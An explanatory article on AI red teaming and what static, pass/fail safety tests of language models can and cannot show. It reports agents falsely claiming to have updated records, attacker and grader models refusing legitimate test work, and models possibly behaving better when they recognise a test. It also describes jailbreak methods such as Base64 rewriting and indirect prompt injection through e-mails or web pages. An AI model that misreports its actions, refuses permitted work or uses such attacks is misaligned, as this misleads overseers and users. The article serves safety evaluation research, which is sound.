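# Limits of static red teaming and pass/fail scoring in finding safety failures of language models

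## How language models are tested for safety

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Developers want the model to decline some requests, such as those for help building a weapon, and to avoid harmful behaviour that nobody requested, such as insulting the user or giving out a stranger's telephone number. One of the most widely used ways to check for these failures is red teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave to find where it fails. Testers send the model adversarial prompts, which are inputs meant to provoke the unwanted behaviour, and a person or a program marks each answer as a pass or a fail.

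### The parts of a safety test

A test of this kind needs a definition of harm, a set of inputs, a model running under particular settings, a judge, and a number that sums up the results.

Researchers often borrow their definition of harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Five developed their own definition and 23 gave none. Most of the others took one from earlier work or left the definition to the scoring software.

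Testers usually start from a list of harmful requests. They can send a request as it stands or first rework it into a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get the model past its restrictions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two crude examples, telling the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's" and rewriting the request in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters. The paper treats the model's settings as part of what is being tested. These include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's message), the temperature (how random the choice of each word is) and the maximum length of an answer. Some attacks work by changing the settings, so testers who name only the model have not fully specified what they tested.

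The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output or a run counts as a failure. In Wan and colleagues' sample, 39 papers used a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories), 35 asked a general language model for a verdict, 14 searched the answer for stock refusal phrases and 13 relied on people. Papers often combined these methods. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the standard it stands in for. If failure means breaking a company policy, for example, the standard would be an expert's ruling on whether the answer broke it. Testers want to know whether an output fails by that standard, but they have only the judge's decision, which is sometimes wrong.

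The usual summary is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that the judge marks as having produced the unwanted behaviour; 66 of the 76 papers report it. In notation close to that of Chouldechova and colleagues, P is the original request, P′ the prompt that the tester actually sends, and L(P′; φ) the answer of model L under settings φ. The judge J compares the answer with the original request and returns 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it did not. Over n attacks:

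ASR = (1/n) · Σ J(L(P′ᵢ; φ); Pᵢ)

A rate of zero is a clean result: a test run in which the testers observed no failure.

An attack's success rate depends on whether the tester counts tries or requests. A model's answers vary by chance, so an attacker who fails can send the same prompt again. Suppose an attack works on 5% of tries and the tries are independent. If the tester counts tries, the rate is 5%. If the tester allows ten tries per request and counts the request as a success when any of them works, the rate is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, for the same model, attack and judge. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) therefore checked whether each attack result was reported with the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts. When a study left these out, they kept only a weaker, qualitative claim from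 it.

### From war games to language models

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a table-top war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the United States government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) dates the practice itself to the Cold War, in the 1960s. In computer security, the US Air Force hired James Anderson in 1971 to run a tiger team, a group of specialists who try to break into a computer on its owner's behalf, according to The CyberWire's *First principles red team blue team operations*. By the 1980s, Majumdar and colleagues write, the National Security Agency had red teams probing classified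 systems.

In security, a red team has a definite target and can generally tell when it has broken in. The AI field borrowed the term and uses it more loosely. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that AI red teaming came to mean mostly prompting, which some experts consider closer to stress testing than to a break-in. Someone has to decide whether a chatbot's reply is bad, so the judge matters more in AI red teaming than in security red teaming.

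In 2016, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. The company said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), most of them at Google's laboratory DeepMind, started from this episode in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They argued that human testing is expensive and therefore yields too few test cases with too little variety, so they had a language model write the cases instead. A "red" model produced questions, a DeepMind chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. Prompted with little more than "List of questions to ask someone", the red model wrote half a million distinct questions. The chatbot answered 18,444 of them (3.7%) offensively.

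Later that year, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, red-teamed language models manually in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They paid 324 American crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an assistant and try to make it behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Anthropic published the resulting 38,961 attacks for other researchers to use.

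Red teaming spread quickly. OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals, in fields from chemistry to law, to help it probe GPT-4. In August 2023, thousands of visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to attack eight models at an event the White House co-hosted. Majumdar and colleagues think the field lost part of the original practice, because red teaming once meant challenging a plan before anyone carried it out, and AI companies mostly apply it to models they have already built.

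### Five choices in the design of a test

Whoever designs a test makes five separate choices, which words like "manual" and "static" tend to blur.

Either people or a program can write the inputs for a safety test. In a static test set, the testers fix all the inputs in advance, while in an adaptive test each input depends on what the model has just done. The exchange can last one turn or many. Outcome-only scoring grades only the last answer or the final state. Trajectory-level evaluation also grades the steps that led there and their order. The trajectory is the ordered record of a conversation or agent run, including messages, tool calls, tool results and any visible reasoning. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by searching files or sending e-mail. The judge can give a binary mark (pass or fail) or a grade on a scale.

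The two papers of 2022 contain at least three different combinations.

| Design choice | Ganguli and colleagues: live conversations | Perez and colleagues: half a million questions | Perez and colleagues: generated dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the inputs | People | A language model | A language model |
| Fixed or adaptive | Adaptive | Fixed | Adaptive |
| Number of turns | Mostly one to four | One | Up to eight per speaker |
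| What the judge grades | Every reply, and the conversation as a whole | The only reply | Every reply, turn by turn |
| Binary or graded | Graded, with a binary version | Binary | Binary |

Human red teamers are highly adaptive, so manual testing is not the same as static testing, though the two are easily confused. When a model refuses a request, a crowdworker can rephrase it, change the subject or pretend to be someone else. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, OpenAI began its testing of GPT-4 with a guess about where the highest risks lay and adjusted it as results came in. Testing becomes static when someone saves the successful prompts and sends the same list to the next model. In a replayed conversation, the human's second message responds to the old model's reply. The new model may have replied quite differently, so a follow-up that once exposed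 a weakness may no longer make sense.

Fixed prompts still have advantages, because every model faces the same inputs and rerunning the test takes little effort. Bousetouane (2026), in *Human-on-the-Bridge*, criticizes red teaming as often "episodic", meaning that a team discovers serious weaknesses once and nobody applies the same pressure to the next version. The paper proposes that experts write traps and scoring rules in advance, which a software tool then uses repeatedly in long conversations. Bousetouane is affiliated with the tool's vendor. Under this proposal, experts supply the ideas and the software writes the messages, so people and programs can share the work of writing a test's inputs.

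A longer test doesn't necessarily give a more detailed score, since a judge can read a whole conversation and still return a single yes or no. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers read whole transcripts and rate each attack from 0 to 4, but in one analysis they converted ratings of 3 or more to 1 and the rest to 0. They also had a model score each of the assistant's replies for harmlessness, then kept only the lowest score from each conversation. This is sensible if the worst reply is what matters, and they found that averaging the scores instead made little difference to their main results. But a conversation that went wrong at the first turn and recovered can get the same score as one that became harmful at the fourth.

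Perez and colleagues scored each reply in their generated dialogues only as offensive or not, but they kept the scores in order. This showed that offensive replies became more common as the adversarial conversations went on, which a single graded score for each conversation would not have shown.

### Finding failures, estimating their rate, certifying a system

Testers run these tests for different purposes, and a result that is useful for one purpose can be nearly worthless for another. When the purpose is discovery, a single reproducible failure is a success, and the search should focus on areas where failures are likely. In one experiment, Perez and colleagues did this by training the red model further, rewarding it whenever the chatbot's reply was offensive. The most aggressive version drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but its questions had become repetitive. 78% of them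 contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

The same chatbot, judged by the same classifier, failed 3.7% of the time on questions from one source and over 40% of the time on questions from another. Both runs worked as searches for failures, but neither rate measures how often the chatbot will offend its users, because their questions come from neither source.

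Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of something unobserved, the probability that an attack succeeds over some population of attacks. Estimating it takes more than a large number of prompts. The tester also has to define the population by stating what counts as success, how the harmful requests are distributed and under what conditions the attacker works. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published comparisons of attack success rates commonly make a mistake like comparing the survival rates of two medical treatments over different periods. If 65% of patients survive two years on a new treatment and 40% survive three years on the old one, the difference is little evidence that the new treatment is better.

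Certification requires still more, because someone must decide that the system is acceptable for some use. That decision requires a view of how much failure is tolerable and some reason to believe that undiscovered failures are rare or mild. CSET (2025), drawing on a workshop with researchers, officials and companies, warns that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, although people often hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe. CSET also says that current red teaming gives no quantifiable result about risk. This seems too strong if a tester defines the population and checks the judge, as Chouldechova and colleagues require, but it is fair to much published research. Ulurmak and Kurban compared public evidence on ten models and declined to certify or rank any of them, leaving that to standardized independent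 evaluation. In their sources, they found no single protocol that covered the several dimensions of safety and that developers applied consistently across those models.

Critics of static red teaming with pass/fail scores make two claims. The first is that fixed and manual probing misses failures. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their own data. Their models were trained partly on Python code, but among nearly 39,000 attacks they observed none that tested the ability to write it. The second claim is that pass/fail scores based only on outcomes hide how failures arise. Bousetouane reports agents that claimed to have updated a record without calling the tool for doing so, while their visible answers looked helpful. Either claim could be true without the other, and a remedy for one problem may leave the other unsolved. For example, testers may use an adaptive attacker but report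 only a percentage, or grade every step of every run but reuse the same few hundred prompts each year.

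## Manual red teaming: what it costs and what it finds

Manual red teaming takes a lot of skilled people's time, and what it finds depends heavily on who those people are. Companies rarely publish what they spend on it. Some of the most detailed figures available come from Anthropic, which has repeatedly paid outsiders to attack one of its safeguards, and from a 2025 public competition to break AI agents.

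### Where the cost lies

A company first has to find testers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic test that drew 800 applications. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the safeguard at least three times.

Testing some subjects requires specialists. A tester with no training in chemistry may get a model to write out a synthesis but not know whether it would work. Languages raise a similar problem. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, note that safety training is particularly weak in languages with little training data. A company will probably struggle to hire testers for many of those languages.

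Someone also has to decide which attacks worked. Anthropic gave most of this job to a language model, which compared each answer with a rubric of key facts from an unprotected model's answer to the same question. People still had to check the grading. Sharma and colleagues reviewed the most serious reports and found that some testers had earned high scores by getting the model to write very long answers, which the researchers thought were much less useful than the scores suggested.

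The work may also harm the people who do it. Red teamers have to get the model to produce disturbing material, sometimes by playing a role in the conversation, whereas content moderators review what others have posted. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes testers repeatedly producing disturbing material and recording how harmful it could be. It also reports that many testers are not full-time employees and may lack the benefits that give access to mental health care.

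It is unclear how much this work harms the people who do it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the question and draws largely on research on content moderators. Ganguli and colleagues consulted professionals who had managed such work at large technology companies. The team warned its workers about what they might see and surveyed its reviewers' well-being, at first after every 100 conversations. The reviewers generally said they enjoyed the task, but they were answering the people who paid them, which gave them some reason to be positive.

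Much of this cost recurs whenever the model changes because, as CSET points out, a red-teaming exercise tests a model at one moment. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four campaigns against four versions of Anthropic's safeguard. Across these campaigns, testers sent nearly 1.7 million queries, and the top reward rose from $25,000 to $35,000.

### A month of attacks on agents

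In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou and colleagues (2025) describe what they call the largest public red-teaming competition to date. Gray Swan AI, a security company, hosted it from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored it alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other laboratories.

The organisers wrote 44 scenarios by hand, each with a simulated agent, a set of tools, rules for the agent to follow and a definition of success. In one, testers succeeded if they got an AI medical assistant to open another patient's records. Twenty-two models powered the agents, and the testers did not know which model they were attacking. The organisers released new scenarios each week. Testers saw each response immediately, so they could adapt their attacks. An automated judge ruled on each attempt first, and government experts heard appeals.

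Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 got an agent to break its rules. The prize fund was $171,800, or about ten cents per attempt and $2.80 per success. These low figures leave out the cost of writing scenarios, running the platform and hearing appeals. The prize fund also averaged less than $100 per participant for up to a month of effort, and few companies could staff regular testing at that rate of pay.

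Every model broke its rules repeatedly in every scenario. Attacks succeeded in 12.7% of sessions on average. A session can contain many attempts, and about 3.4% of individual attempts succeeded (62,000 of 1.8 million). The per-session rate was 5.7% when testers addressed the agent directly and 27.1% when the harmful instruction reached it in outside material, such as a web page or an e-mail.

Comparisons between the models need some care because OpenAI's o3 joined late. The organisers warn that this may have inflated its failure rate, presumably because the testers had already practised on the other models.

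The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. Most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries. The testers had therefore found many weaknesses that models share, which makes their work more valuable than a list of one product's faults.

### Anthropic's bounty and its public demonstration

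Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters that check user messages and model responses and block exchanges that look dangerous. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Their main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single approaches that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. Someone planning a chemical weapon would need help with many steps, so one answer would be of little use.

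The first large test was a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Over two months, testers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions they got answered. An answer counted if its rubric score was at least half that of an unprotected model's answer.

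Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours on red teaming, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on hours that testers reported themselves. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per hour, though the money went mostly to people whose attacks worked. The testers submitted 113 reports. Nine of them answered more than six of the ten questions at the required level of detail, and none answered all ten.

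The red teaming found no universal jailbreaks, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it too restrictive to sell.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demo with eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web page announcing the results, reports that 13,960 people tried the demo for more than 10,000 hours in total. It mostly covers the 339 people who got past at least one question, who spent about 3,700 hours on the demo. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

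The public test found a kind of failure that the bounty had not. The bounty hunters didn't necessarily overlook it, because the tests differed in several ways. The questions were different, and the demo graded answers automatically, which gave testers much quicker feedback than the bounty's single retry. Anthropic had also developed a less restrictive version of the classifiers by then. The demo's own timing is stronger evidence that a test can miss failures, because Anthropic would have reported a clean result for the same system if it had closed the demo after five days.

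Later campaigns found more vulnerabilities. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets a model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version of the safeguard | Queries from testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | Four, at half detail |
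| One filter reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | One, at half detail |
| Cheap filter, with a stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail |
| Version built for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | None at half detail |

The version in the top row has the same basic design as the bounty's prototype, but it refused far less ordinary traffic. Testers broke it four times, judged by the same standard that no bounty hunter had met. The rate of discovery fell from about 19 per million queries for that version to about 5 for the version built for everyday use. Better filters probably explain the drop, but Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns, and the lower rate is based on only one discovery.

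### Why the findings depend on the testers

A company planning a red-teaming exercise has to guess what harm its model might do. CSET explains that these guesses shape who tests the model and which scenarios they get, so a harm nobody expected may go untested. The choice of questions matters even within one subject. In Anthropic's bounty, only four reports had an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 had one to the easiest. The same safeguard would have looked much weaker against ten questions like the easiest one.

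Payment rules also influence what testers look for. Sharma and colleagues paid their testers as soon as an answer reached half of an unprotected model's detail, and acknowledge that the testers might have found more powerful attacks with a reason to continue. Their most successful testers often exploited the grading instead of defeating the filters. The human competition described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) awarded $8,000 to the top scorer and $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge. The $200 prize encourages people to shorten an attack that already works. Anthropic later reduced its rewards for attacks that worked on only a few questions, because it wanted testers to look for universal ones.

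Time also limits what manual red teaming finds. The person who found the only universal jailbreak against Anthropic's combined filter reported spending 100 hours on it. A tester who stopped after two full working weeks would have reported finding none.

The third system in the table provides the best evidence that the choice of testers matters. No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools, so their success may be due as much to the tools as to their skill. Either way, the bounty's result showed what one group of testers had managed to do.

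People sometimes find problems that nobody asked them to look for. One report in the first bounty seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 tokens (roughly, words or pieces of words) after the filter had flagged an answer. The filter had worked correctly, so testing it alone would not have revealed the fault.

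Other researchers can seldom repeat this work. A tester's skill is hard to write down, and Anthropic began requiring testers to document how they had developed their attacks only in its later campaigns. Organisers also have good reason to keep working attacks secret, since criminals could use them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition that produced a set of 2,679 attacks. The organisers released the testing software but held back most of the attacks, offering to run the full set on request, so outsiders have to take much of the result on trust.

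### Automation as the reply

Much of this labour looks automatable. Dheekonda and colleagues, of the security firm Dreadnode, argue that red teamers spend more time writing code to connect their tools than attacking models. Their product replaces that code with an AI agent. The tester describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent picks from more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of altering a prompt, runs the attacks, has a language model score the answers, and sorts the results by severity.

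In a test on Llama Scout, a model from Meta, the agent carried out 674 attacks in about three hours, using 68 harmful goals, three attack methods and five ways of presenting each request. The attacks involved 7,727 separate trials, or roughly 2,600 per hour. In the last of Anthropic's four campaigns, testers averaged about 114 attempts per hour of work. The tasks differed, but the gap in speed is large enough to show why automation appeals to companies.

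The success rate is harder to interpret. Dheekonda and colleagues report about 85%, which matches the 573 "findings" they list from 674 attacks. But they classify only 401 of the attacks (59.5%) as jailbreaks, with 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. The jailbreaks and partial successes total 421, which is also the number of findings rated medium severity or higher. The 85% figure therefore appears to include 152 low-severity findings in which the model refused. The same language model served as attacker and judge.

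The authors warn that automated judges make mistakes, that no fixed catalogue of attacks is complete, and that a full assessment would take days. They also did not compare the agent's choices with those of human experts. They timed the three hours, but the "weeks" they give for manual work describe normal practice and were not measured on the same 68 goals. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) does compare manual and automated attempts, using 214,271 attempts on Dreadnode's own practice platform, and found that automated ones succeeded more often (69.5% against 47.6%). However, only 5.2% of users automated their attacks, and they may have been more skilled than the rest.

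A fast program would be of little use if it kept writing the same test. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for agents. Its system starts from a list of the agent's tools and a type of risk, such as leaking private information. It names six specific harmful outcomes and writes five tests for each. Before writing a new test, it reads the earlier ones for that outcome so that it can write a different one.

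For each agent and type of risk, the researchers counted how many different sequences of tool calls the tests were designed to provoke. SIRAJ averaged 28.4 out of a possible 30. When a model wrote the 30 tests without seeing its earlier ones, the average was 15.6. Agent-SafetyBench, an existing static test set, averaged 5.8.

The comparison with the static set favors SIRAJ, which had 1,920 tests against 429. When the researchers cut SIRAJ to 429 tests, its average fell to 6.6. With 429 tests, there were fewer than seven for each agent and type of risk, so neither set could have scored much higher. Most of the advantage therefore came from the number of tests, which automation makes easy to increase. The comparison with 15.6 is better evidence for the method itself, since both versions wrote 30 tests.

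SIRAJ also rewrites its tests as attacks and changes them after each failure. The tests remained varied, with an average of 94% of the tool sequences still unique.

### What automation leaves to people

A program can provoke many different actions while using the same few ideas. SIRAJ's attacker chooses from 13 named strategies that the researchers collected from earlier work, plus an open option for any other strategy. People also supplied the risk categories and the example tests that the system imitates.

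Anthropic's results suggest that people can find failures that automated tests miss. The company tested its updated chemical-weapons classifiers on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, and only 4.4% succeeded. Sharma and colleagues found that no single way of altering the prompts could get answers to all ten test questions, and took this as a sign that the classifiers would resist universal jailbreaks. In the public demo, also on chemical weapons, a person found a universal jailbreak within a week. Cunningham and colleagues now recommend regular human red teaming alongside automated tests, because relying only on automated tests can produce a defence that fits those tests too closely.

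Automated testers sometimes refuse to do the work. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda said that the model directing Dreadnode's agent had at times treated a legitimate test as a harmful request and refused to plan it. Models with strong safety training refuse most often on subjects such as self-harm and weapons, where testing matters a great deal, so Dreadnode used a more compliant model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic found that its automated grader had also refused to grade about 1% of submissions in the public demo, and 10% for one of the questions. Few results would have changed, but Anthropic learned this only by going back through the grader's records.

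Dheekonda also said that skilled people still do better than the agent at long chains of reasoning, at deception that depends on context, and at new kinds of systems with little history of attacks. This is his professional judgement, and he acknowledged that nobody had formally compared the agent with experts. His judgement still carries some weight because he has an interest in saying the opposite.

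People also have to check the program's findings. The Llama Scout run produced 573 findings, 232 of them marked critical, and someone has to decide which are mistakes by the judge and which matter for a particular product. At five minutes each, reviewing all 573 would take about 48 hours, sixteen times as long as the attacks.

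## What a clean test result proves

When a test finds failures, reviewers can examine each one. A clean result leaves them nothing to examine, and the developer still has to decide how much safer the model looks. Testing can never prove a model safe, but a clean result can support a weaker claim, and we can calculate how weak it is with simple arithmetic.

### Why testing cannot be exhaustive

The argument for the warning starts with the number of possible inputs. If a prompt is 20 tokens long and only ten choices make sense at each position, there are 10²⁰ possible prompts. A program sending a million per second would need more than three million years to try them all, and real prompts can be thousands of tokens long.

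Trying every prompt once would not be enough either, because a model's answers vary by chance. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful one. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. That figure may be too high, because an automated judge marked the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged an average of one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests even if the model never failed.

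No finite test can prove that a model has no failures, although a single confirmed failure proves that it can fail. A pass shows only that the model behaved acceptably on that occasion, and no number of passes covers the prompts that nobody sent.

This is also true of drugs and aircraft, and few people would stop testing those. Kaur (2026) makes the comparison with medicine in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. In early drug approvals, the absence of side effects in small trials counted as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, trials continued but had to be large enough to support the claims based on them.

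### How often a flawed model passes

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the prompts that a tester might draw, and the tester draws n of them independently. The model passes each one with probability 1 − p, so the probability that it passes them all is:

P(no failures in n trials) = (1 − p)ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used static test set, has 520 harmful requests. If a model fails on one prompt in 1,000, a test of that size has about a 59% chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of finding no failures.

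Testers don't know p, so they work out which failure rates would make a clean result unlikely, conventionally meaning a probability below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 medical paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand.

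For 520 prompts with no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.58%. The exact 95% bound is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 prompts. A model with a higher failure rate would have passed all 520 prompts less than 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the tested model's true rate is below 0.57%. Calculating that chance also requires an estimate of how risky the model was, made before seeing the test result.

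Many tests are smaller than AdvBench. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that commonly used sets of harmful prompts have 100 to 500 entries and that some studies use as few as 40. A clean result on 40 prompts gives an upper bound of about 7% on the failure rate.

These bounds are loose for products that people use millions of times. A model that fails once in 100,000 uses will fail about 100 times in ten million, yet it would get a clean result on a 520-prompt test 99.5% of the time and on a 100,000-prompt test 37% of the time. Whether 100 failures are tolerable depends on the harm, since a company might accept 100 rude answers but not 100 working recipes for a nerve agent.

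### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur asks how far a clean result should move someone who is unsure about a model, and compares two hypotheses. Under the riskier one, the model fails at rate p. Under the safer one, it fails at half that rate, which Kaur describes as the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the riskier hypothesis divided by its probability under the safer one:

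Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

The odds of the riskier hypothesis after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the safer hypothesis.

If a model passes all 520 prompts in a test, and its failure rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, that result is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Someone who gave the higher rate a 50% chance before the test should lower that to about 44%. If the two possible rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the result is about 0.07 times as likely at the higher rate, and the same person should move from 50% to about 7%. A clean result is weaker evidence about rarer failures because even a model with the higher rate would probably have passed.

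The formula also gives the number of clean prompts a developer needs. If τ is the largest ratio the developer will accept, n must be at least ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)], or roughly −2 ln τ / p. Kaur calculates the following sample sizes, where each column heading is the riskier model's failure rate.

| What a clean result should achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
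| Halve the odds of the riskier hypothesis | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leave the riskier model less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Testing for a failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many prompts. AdvBench has enough prompts to meet three of the four goals when the failure rate is 1 in 100, but none of them when it is 1 in 1,000. The right goal depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A regulator who starts at even odds that a model is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, needs a clean result to cut those odds a hundredfold. Showing that a new model fails half as often as an old one takes even more prompts. If the old model fails on 1 in 100 prompts, the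 test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Kaur's two theorems follow from the same formula once the tester sets a budget. The budget allows a large enough test if the failure rate is above a certain boundary, but not if it is below, however varied the prompts are. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts and the modest goal of halving the odds, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000. For rarer failures, Kaur recommends that the field stop asking for larger test sets and look for other kinds of evidence.

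The budget of 100,000 is an assumption, and automated testers can exceed it. Perez and colleagues' red model wrote half a million questions in 2022, though many were probably too similar to count as independent. A budget of a million independent prompts would move the boundary to about 1 in 720,000. The definition of the safer model matters less, because even if that model never failed, the number of samples required would fall by only about half.

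Developers can also make failures more common by having the judge count borderline answers as failures. A clean result is then stronger evidence of safety, because a riskier model would have been more likely to fail at least once. But this is useful for serious harms only if models that avoid borderline answers also avoid seriously harmful ones.

Kaur finds that whether one failure outweighs a clean result depends on the riskier model's failure rate. For 520 prompts, the two carry equal weight when that model fails about 0.133% of the time, or once in 750 prompts. At lower rates, the single failure is stronger evidence. At 1 in 1,000, for example, one failure multiplies the odds of the riskier hypothesis by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by only 1.3. At 1 in 100, a clean result is the stronger evidence, dividing the odds by about 14.

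In the example at 1 in 100, the riskier model should fail about five times in 520 prompts and the safer one two or three times. A single failure, like a clean result, is therefore evidence for the safer model, and it divides the odds that the model is the riskier one by about seven. A single failure counts against the model but is weaker evidence than a clean result only when the riskier model's failure rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

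All of this concerns how often a model fails, not whether it can produce a certain output at all. One reproducible failure practically proves that it can, while a clean result is almost no evidence either way.

### Why an adaptive campaign is one trial

The formula counts independent trials. In a static test set, each prompt can be a trial. The prompts in an adaptive campaign are not independent, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. A second trial requires someone to start again with a different tester or random seed and nothing carried over. By this reasoning, the 198,000 queries in the last of Anthropic's campaigns against its own filters count as fewer trials, probably closer to the number of testers who worked separately.

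One campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts if it usually finds failures in unsafe models and seldom finds them in safe ones. Let q₁ be the probability that the campaign finds a failure in an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it finds one in an acceptably safe model. A campaign that finds no failure multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

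Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1. A clean campaign then multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.9, cutting them ninefold. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a static test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same. If q₀ is instead 0.85, the attacker breaks nearly every model, safe or not, and a clean campaign multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.15, or two-thirds. Five clean campaigns in a row would then cut the odds by a factor of 7.6, less than one does when q₀ is 0.1.

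Both attackers break 90% of unsafe models, so readers can't distinguish the attackers if a developer reports only that success rate. Measuring q₁ requires running the campaign against a model already known to be unsafe. Laboratories often build such models, according to Kaur, but almost none report the result. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean campaign is weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

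Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs. Kaur assumes the failure rates and uses illustrative values for q₁ and q₀. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, so the sample sizes are easy to check. It is harder to know which column of the table applies to a particular harm. Kaur describes the rates for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as contested and largely unmeasured. It is also unknown whether adaptive testing could find very rare failures without ten times the effort for each tenfold drop in the rate.

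### What more prompts cannot fix

Many test sets contain families of similar prompts, such as rewordings of one request. A model that refuses one version will often refuse the others, so 25 versions of a request provide less information than 25 unrelated requests. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

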